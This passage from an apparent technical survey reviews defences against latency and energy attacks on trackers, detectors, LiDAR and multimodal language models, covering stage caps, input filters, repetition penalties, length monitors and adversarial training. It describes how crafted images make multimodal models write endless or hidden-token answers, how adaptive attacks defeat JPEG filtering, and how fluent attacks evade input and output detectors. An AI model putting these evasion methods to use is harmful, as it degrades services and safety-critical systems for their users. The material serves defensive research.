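| No attack, full defence | 20.5 | 4.35 ms | 0% |
| Attack, no defence | 1,677.7 | 139.90 ms | 100% |
| Attack, only the two extra responses | 365.0 | 44.18 ms | 100% |
| Attack, only the stage caps | 489.7 | 12.62 ms | 79.6% |
| Attack, full defence | 1.8 | 6.27 ms | 0.7% |

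The stage caps alone removed more than nine-tenths of the added tracking time. However, the number of tracks in memory kept rising throughout the test, because most tracks that the caps excluded from matching never expired in this version of ByteTrack. A longer attack would therefore probably have caused more delay.

The full defence met nearly every deadline, but it kept an average of only 1.8 tracks in a scene that normally has about 20. When the anomaly lasts, TrackShield deletes every new track, because a new track is both young and seldom matched, and two such warning signs are enough for deletion. The original tracks gradually disappear because the attack prevents the tracker from matching them. Within about 130 images, the tracker holds only one or two objects. A car that relied on this output would get it on time, but with almost all the traffic missing. Gu and colleagues state that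 the defence aims to keep the tracker responsive and does not restore its accuracy.

In normal use, the defence adds about one millisecond to each image's tracking time and, at a cautious setting, lowers MOTA, a standard score for tracking accuracy, by about one point. Gu and colleagues report in the survey that MOTA falls from 57.19 to 14.70 at the most aggressive setting. The caps may also suit the test unusually well, since the team set them from clean images of the same scene. A vehicle that enters a busier street could reach the caps without any attack.

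The results were similar on the five other scenes in which the attack worked, with tracking 24.5 to 26.9 times faster than without the defence. The attacked images came from a search against an undefended tracker, so the experiments do not show how TrackShield performs when the attacker optimises against it. TrackShield has been tested only with cameras, though the same kind of cap could protect a tracker that uses LiDAR detections.

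### Why separate limits do not bound the whole system

A system can stay within the cap on every protected stage and still take far too long. In a test with BoT-SORT-ReID, a tracker that also compares the appearance of objects, TrackShield's caps held, but the tracking stage took 10.94 seconds under attack. About 10.85 of those seconds went to computing the appearance of every detection before the caps applied. A cap between the detector and the tracker would reduce that work, so the defences in *TrackShield* and *TrackFlood* complement each other.

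Token caps have a similar gap when language models call other models or tools, because they limit the length of each call but not the number of calls. Suppose one call triggers three more, each of those triggers another three, and this continues for four rounds. Including the first, that makes 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 calls. With a cap of 1,000 tokens per call, they could still produce 121,000 tokens.

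Limits can also turn a delay into another kind of failure. The survey describes AESOP, an attack on a chain of several models. With the defences tested against it, which included limited buffers and batching, the operator had to either accept a collapse in throughput or discard 96.7% of the data. Gu and colleagues found no defence shown to limit a hostile workload from the input to the final outcome. They propose an overall budget for each request, in addition to the limits on separate stages.

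An overall limit can protect a service, but it may also make the service much worse for ordinary users. One defence against GateDrain, the attack that pushes requests from a small local model to a large cloud model, gives each user a separate budget. This protected logged-in customers but did not limit the total load from an attacker with many identities. Adding a shared limit for all anonymous requests cut the 99th-percentile delay for normal requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. It also raised the share of legitimate anonymous requests denied access to the cloud model from 2.8% to 52.1%. The small local model had to answer those requests, and accuracy across all normal requests fell from 89.7% to 85.5%.

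## Filtering inputs, detecting attacks and training models to resist them

An operator can try to filter the perturbation out of the input, detect the attack while it runs, or train the model to resist it, instead of capping the work. The hardest test of such a defence is an adaptive attack, in which the attacker includes the defence in the search for a crafted input. Few of these defences have been tested this way.

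### How a filter weakens a perturbation

JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and represents each block with 64 coefficients, one for each pattern of coarser or finer detail. It then rounds each coefficient to a multiple of a fixed step size, which is usually larger for finer detail.

Suppose a perturbation changes every pixel of a greyscale block by 8 levels. If the change spreads evenly over the 64 patterns, it alters each coefficient by 8. With a rounding step of 40, a coefficient that was 0 becomes 8 and rounds back to 0, so that part of the perturbation disappears. A coefficient that was 15 may become 23, which rounds to 40 instead of 0, so rounding sometimes enlarges a change. An attacker can also concentrate the perturbation in one pattern, altering a single coefficient by up to 64, a change that remains after rounding.

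Shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels, so changes in opposite directions partly cancel out. It can also reduce the number of boxes a detector can propose. YOLOv5 proposes at most 25,200 boxes for an image of 640 by 640 pixels, but only 6,300 at half the width and height, which cuts the number of possible pairs of boxes to about a sixteenth. No perturbation can raise that maximum. However, the detector may miss small or distant objects in the smaller image.

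Diffusion purification adds random noise to an image, which masks fine perturbations. A generative model trained to remove noise then reconstructs a clean image. This usually requires running a large network several times per image, and the model may alter important details.

### Results on camera detectors

Gu and colleagues report that adaptive resizing cut the NMS time of an attacked YOLOv5-large detector by 90.18%. Of the filters they review for attacks on NMS, this is the only one with a published effect on running time.

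Monteuuis and colleagues tested two other filters in their EVADE experiments, JPEG compression and the diffusion purifier PDM-Pure. On YOLOv8n, the four attacks produced 152–300 boxes after NMS. PDM-Pure cut this to 5 for every attack, the same number as for normal images put through the filter. It reduced the count to 4 or 5 on two other YOLO models. JPEG compression did nearly as well on YOLOv8n, although Overload still produced 55 boxes. It was less reliable on YOLOv12n, where Daedalus still produced 64.

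These counts, like those for the cap on final detections in the same study, do not directly measure how much work NMS does. But a filter acts before the detector, so it probably also reduces the number of boxes that enter NMS. Neither filter was tested against an adaptive attack.

DefQ applies the same idea to multi-exit classifiers, which stop after an early layer when their prediction is confident enough. The DeepSloth attack makes them run more layers. DefQ identifies the frequencies that DeepSloth changes and rounds them more coarsely, which the camera's JPEG software can do. On three networks, it restored the share of images that exit early to at least 85%.

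### When the attacker knows the filter

Attackers who rely on gradients can get around JPEG compression, even though its rounding step has no useful gradient. They usually apply the real filter to the image but use a smooth substitute when computing the gradient, much as SlowLiDAR does for its grid. If the filter is random, they average the gradient over many random versions of it.

*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested both techniques with perturbations that lower a local model's confidence, so that it sends more requests to the cloud. According to the survey, the adaptive attacks defeated all twelve preprocessing methods tested, including JPEG compression, added noise, median filtering, random resizing and reduced colour depth. At least 99.8% of the attacked requests again went to the cloud. DefQ's developers had expected such filters to withstand adaptive attacks.

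The result may not apply equally to every latency attack, because making a classifier less confident is probably easier than producing thousands of separate boxes or keeping a language model writing for a thousand tokens. The twelve methods also did not include diffusion purification. Still, the success of JPEG compression against an attacker who did not expect it is weak evidence that it would stop one who did.

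### Filters for multimodal models

No published study seems to have tested purification against verbose images or their successors. Gu and colleagues doubt that purification would work against attacks whose harmful content lies in the meaning of the input. That objection applies to malicious prompts, but a verbose image works through small changes to its pixels, which a filter could remove. Latent-diffusion purification is designed for the image encoders of multimodal models, but its developers evaluated it against attacks on accuracy.

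A filter may have to remove most of the perturbation to be useful. Hidden Tail lost nearly all its effect on Qwen2.5-VL-7B when Zhang and colleagues lowered its perturbation size limit from 64 to 8, but answers still averaged 1,008 tokens at a limit of 32 and 748 at 16. They optimised a new perturbation for each limit, so filtering the strongest one would probably weaken the attack more than these figures suggest. An attacker who adapts to the filter could recover some of the difference.

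Filtering can also have side effects, as in an experiment described earlier where JPEG compression alone lengthened BLIP's answers by 29%. Compression is less likely to help against visible patches, such as those in *VidDoS* and ChronoPatch, because they replace pixels outright and can use coarse patterns. Methods that locate and remove patches exist, but researchers evaluated them on attacks that hide objects from a detector.

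### Checks on LiDAR data

A common filter for point clouds measures how far each point lies from its nearest neighbours and removes the most isolated ones. It could catch many of the points that SlowLiDAR adds. If the published Chamfer distances are in square metres and average over the whole cloud, the added points lie at a root-mean-square distance of at least 4 metres from the original ones. But an adaptive attacker could evade the filter by placing the added points in small clusters. Real points also lie further apart at long range, so a strict filter would remove the points on distant pedestrians. The neighbour search also adds delay to every sweep.

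Another check compares each point with the fixed directions in which the sensor fires its lasers. It needs only a short calculation per point and would expose a file edited without regard to those directions. An attacker who kept to them could still do harm, since SlowLiDAR did so and made PointPillars propose about 90 times its normal number of boxes.

Software can also compare successive sweeps after correcting for the car's movement. An object that appears in only one sweep may be false, but it may also be a child who has just run into view. At ten sweeps per second, waiting for a second sweep takes 100 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres. An attacker who can edit one sweep can probably make false objects persist across several.

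Of these kinds of LiDAR check, only comparison between vehicles seems to have been tested against a latency attack. The method tested, ROBOSAC, runs detection repeatedly, which made the delay from CP-FREEZER much longer. A useful check would have to reject false data before NMS runs. Gu and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on real-time defence against LiDAR attacks that use physical objects, but their table of defences against latency and energy attacks includes no LiDAR method.

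### Recognising repetition

A loop is the easiest sign of an attack to detect, and the server can act on it before the answer reaches the output cap. Gao and colleagues, who developed RECITE, propose a defence that looks for repeated segments in the most recent part of the answer. It changes the scores of the tokens in the most frequent segment:

l′ = l × (1 + α f)

Here l is a token's original score, f is the number of times the segment occurs, and α sets the strength. A positive α would raise positive scores instead of lowering them, so the implementation presumably uses a negative α or treats positive scores differently.

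The defence shortened RECITE's answers by more than 50% on average and by up to 95% in some cases. Since the attacked answers were about 2,000 tokens long, a 50% cut would still leave about 1,000, or 16 times the normal length for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Ordinary answers hardly changed in length, going from 36.22 to 36.24 tokens on InstructBLIP, from 41.84 to 40.10 on LLaVA and from 49.82 to 48.54 on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Gao and colleagues warn that a strong penalty can harm the quality of normal answers, which these lengths do not measure. The penalty could also affect tables, song lyrics and program code, where repetition is legitimate.

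Checking only the text of a request does not help against an attack in the image. Gao and colleagues measured the perplexity of prompts, which is high when a language model predicts the text poorly. RECITE's prompts scored about 40, compared with about 200 for ordinary prompts and between 5,000 and 17,000 for attacks that use strange text. A language model acting as judge also recognised the text attacks but missed RECITE. Both checks examined only the question, which was harmless, and the attack was in the image.

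### Length, entropy and running time as warning signs

Defenders can flag unusually long answers without knowing anything about the attack. The Hidden Tail experiments allow a rough estimate of how well this would work, because they include the share of normal answers that reached the 2,048-token cap.

| Model | Normal answers at the cap | Verbose images | Hidden Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0% | 15% | 72% |
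| MiMo-VL-7B | 3% | 52% | 84% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 45% | 68% |

MiMo-VL is a reasoning model, and some of its normal answers are very long. If one request in a thousand were a Hidden Tail attack, an alarm triggered when an answer reached the length cap would catch about 84% of attacks, but it would also flag about 30 normal answers per thousand requests, or 36 false alarms for each real one. The alarm would come too late to save any computation on that answer, although the operator could use it to limit the user or block the image. A lower threshold would catch more attacks, and sooner, but would flag more normal answers.

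The entropy of the model's predictions is another possible signal, but verbose images raise it, while a RECITE loop lowers it with each repetition. A monitor would therefore need both an upper and a lower limit, and an attacker could try to stay between them. None of the attack studies described here reports a false-alarm rate for such a monitor.

Time and energy readings can reveal a slowdown whatever its cause, but on a shared server the GPU's power reading combines all the requests in a batch. For attacks that reduce the number of zero activations in a network, Gu and colleagues suggest monitoring the share of nonzero activations. Müller and Quiring's results for nearly uniform pictures suggest that this could produce false alarms on plain images. A photograph of a blank wall, for example, might have a higher share of nonzero activations than a crafted image.

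### Hidden and fluent answers

A filter that checks only the text shown to the user would miss Hidden Tail's special tokens, but the serving software could block every special token that doesn't belong in an answer. Blocking one would not be enough, because all seven that Zhang and colleagues tried on Qwen2.5-VL-7B worked, with 70 to 89% of answers reaching the length cap. Some of the seven mark where objects are in a picture, so a model that locates objects may need them. The attacker might also switch to blank spaces or other text that users barely notice, though the experiments did not test this.

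Fluent answers are harder to recognise because they contain no single pattern that a filter could block. A detector using Ni and colleagues' definition of a loop would catch at most 1.9% of the answers to their joint image-and-prompt attack. ReasoningBomb, a text-prompt attack, got past an input check 99.8% of the time, an output check 98.7% of the time, and both together 98.4% of the time. Long reasoning about a puzzle can look much the same whether the puzzle is a real problem or was written as an attack.

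An operator could use another language model to judge whether a long answer is still useful, but that adds computation to every answer it checks. The checking model may also be vulnerable, since Gu and colleagues describe attacks that make such safety models get stuck in long reasoning.

### Adversarial training of camera detectors

In adversarial training, developers repeatedly attack the model while training it and teach it to give correct results on the attacked inputs. *Can't Slow me Down* adapts this method to latency attacks and to the hardware that will run the detector.

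The paper models NMS time as the sum of the time to compare the boxes and the time to move data between the GPU and the CPU. If C boxes enter NMS, the detector meets its deadline when

aC² + bC < T − T₀

where T is the deadline, T₀ is the network's own running time, and a and b depend on the hardware. Solving for the largest permitted number of boxes gives

C = [−b + √(b² + 4a(T − T₀))] / 2a

The version printed in the paper omits −b and has a minus sign before 4a, so a longer deadline would allow fewer boxes. It is unclear whether the team's code contains the same error.

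The main bottleneck was comparing boxes on small Jetson boards and moving data on desktop cards. A faster GPU therefore does not remove the problem entirely. Even on an A100, the strongest attacks pushed processing beyond the 33 milliseconds available per image at 30 images per second.

The training attack raises the detector's score for whether a region contains any object. This closely resembles the effect of a latency attack but does not tie the training to one attack's loss. The team also found that false objects appear more easily in the background than on top of real ones, so they mask the real objects to concentrate the training attack on the background. They start with masks that fully cover the objects and shrink the masks until the number of boxes under attack fits the hardware limit.

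In tests on PASCAL VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs, the defence raised the processing rate under attack on a Jetson Orin NX from 13 to 43 images per second. This cut the time per image from about 77 to 23 milliseconds, which meets the 33-millisecond deadline. The defence reduced accuracy on normal images much more for driving scenes than for everyday photographs. The table gives accuracy for YOLOv5s as mAP50, the average precision when a box must overlap the real object by at least half to count as correct.

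| Images | Normal input, before training | Normal input, after | Overload attack, before | Overload attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, everyday scenes | 73.3 | 68.9 | 4.5 | 53.3 |
| MS-COCO, everyday scenes | 51.3 | 43.6 | 7.9 | 36.7 |
| BDD, driving | 50.7 | 34.6 | 4.7 | 26.5 |

The paper highlights the loss of 4.4 points on PASCAL VOC, but the detector lost 16.1 points on driving scenes, almost a third of its normal accuracy. Two earlier training methods had similar losses on driving scenes, so the problem may be a general difficulty with small objects on large backgrounds. A car maker using this defense would have to accept many more missed or misplaced objects on every journey, even if no attack ever occurred.

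The main experiments used three published attacks, Daedalus, Phantom Sponges and Overload, but no attack designed to get past the new training.

### Training language models and LiDAR detectors

Adversarial training has also worked on multi-exit versions of the text model BERT. The SlowBERT attack made these models use 11.49 layers on average, but after training on sentences with some words swapped or replaced by synonyms, they used 6.1 to 6.4 under attack, no more than they had normally used. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by about 8 to 18 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

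Gu and colleagues list no equivalent for the length of a multimodal model's answers. Developers could train a model to give its normal answer to verbose images, but making those images is slow. Ni and colleagues needed 80 minutes per image for Qwen2.5-VL, and at that rate one graphics card would take about 556 days to make 10,000 images. A much shorter search would make training practical, as it did for the camera detectors, but the model might learn to resist only weak attacks.

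Training against repetition takes fewer resources because it needs no crafted images. Zhang and colleagues describe two such methods in their survey of resource-consumption threats. Unlikelihood training penalises a model for giving high probability to unwanted repetition, and Repetition Dropout randomly hides repeated words from the model's attention during training. Researchers developed these methods to improve ordinary text, mostly in models that do not read images. They might make RECITE's loops harder to sustain, but would probably do little against an answer that rambles without repeating itself. Zhang and colleagues also caution that many of the mitigations they review are meant to improve efficiency, not security.

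Other changes to a model reduce the damage without preventing the attack. Pruning, which removes less important connections, cut the extra energy caused by sponge poisoning from about 4 times to 1.3 times, but also lowered accuracy somewhat. BlindSight skips part of the attention computation in multimodal models, which reduces their arithmetic by 32 to 41%, but an attacked answer would still be as long as before.

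Adversarial training against latency attacks is still only a plausible idea for LiDAR. Developers could train on sweeps made with SlowLiDAR's losses, but its full search takes 2,000 steps per sweep. The training could also reduce accuracy, as it did on driving images, since most of a LiDAR scene is also background and distant objects consist of only a few points.

### The tested defences compared

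The effects below are measured in different ways, so they can't be ranked against each other. The last column shows whether the published test included an attacker who optimised against the defence.

| Defence | System | Measured effect | Cost | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive resizing | YOLOv5-large | NMS time under attack down 90% | Probable loss of small objects | None reported |
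| JPEG compression | YOLOv8n | Near-normal box count for three of four attacks | Some loss of image detail | No |
| Diffusion purification | Three YOLO detectors | Box count back to 4–5 | Extra network runs for every image | No |
| DefQ | Multi-exit image classifiers | At least 85% early exits | Coarser image detail | Not in its own tests; similar filters later failed |
| Twelve preprocessing methods | Local model with cloud backup | At least 99.8% of attacked requests still sent to the cloud | Varies by method | Yes, and it defeated all twelve |
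| ROBOSAC | Shared LiDAR data | Most accuracy restored | Latency increase rose from 81 to 778 times normal | No |
| Sliding-window repetition penalty | Multimodal models under RECITE | Answers over 50% shorter | Ordinary length changed by 4% or less; possible loss of quality | No |
| Input and output detectors | Reasoning models under ReasoningBomb | 98.4–99.8% of attacks missed | No false-alarm rate given | Unclear |
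| Hardware-aware adversarial training | YOLO detectors on a Jetson Orin NX | 13 to 43 images per second under attack | 4.4–16.1 points of accuracy on YOLOv5s | Not in the main tests |
| Adversarial training on altered text | Multi-exit BERT | 11.49 layers down to 6.1–6.4 | About 8–18 points of accuracy | None reported |
| Pruning | Models with sponge poisoning | Energy overhead from about 4 to 1.3 times | Some loss of accuracy | None reported |
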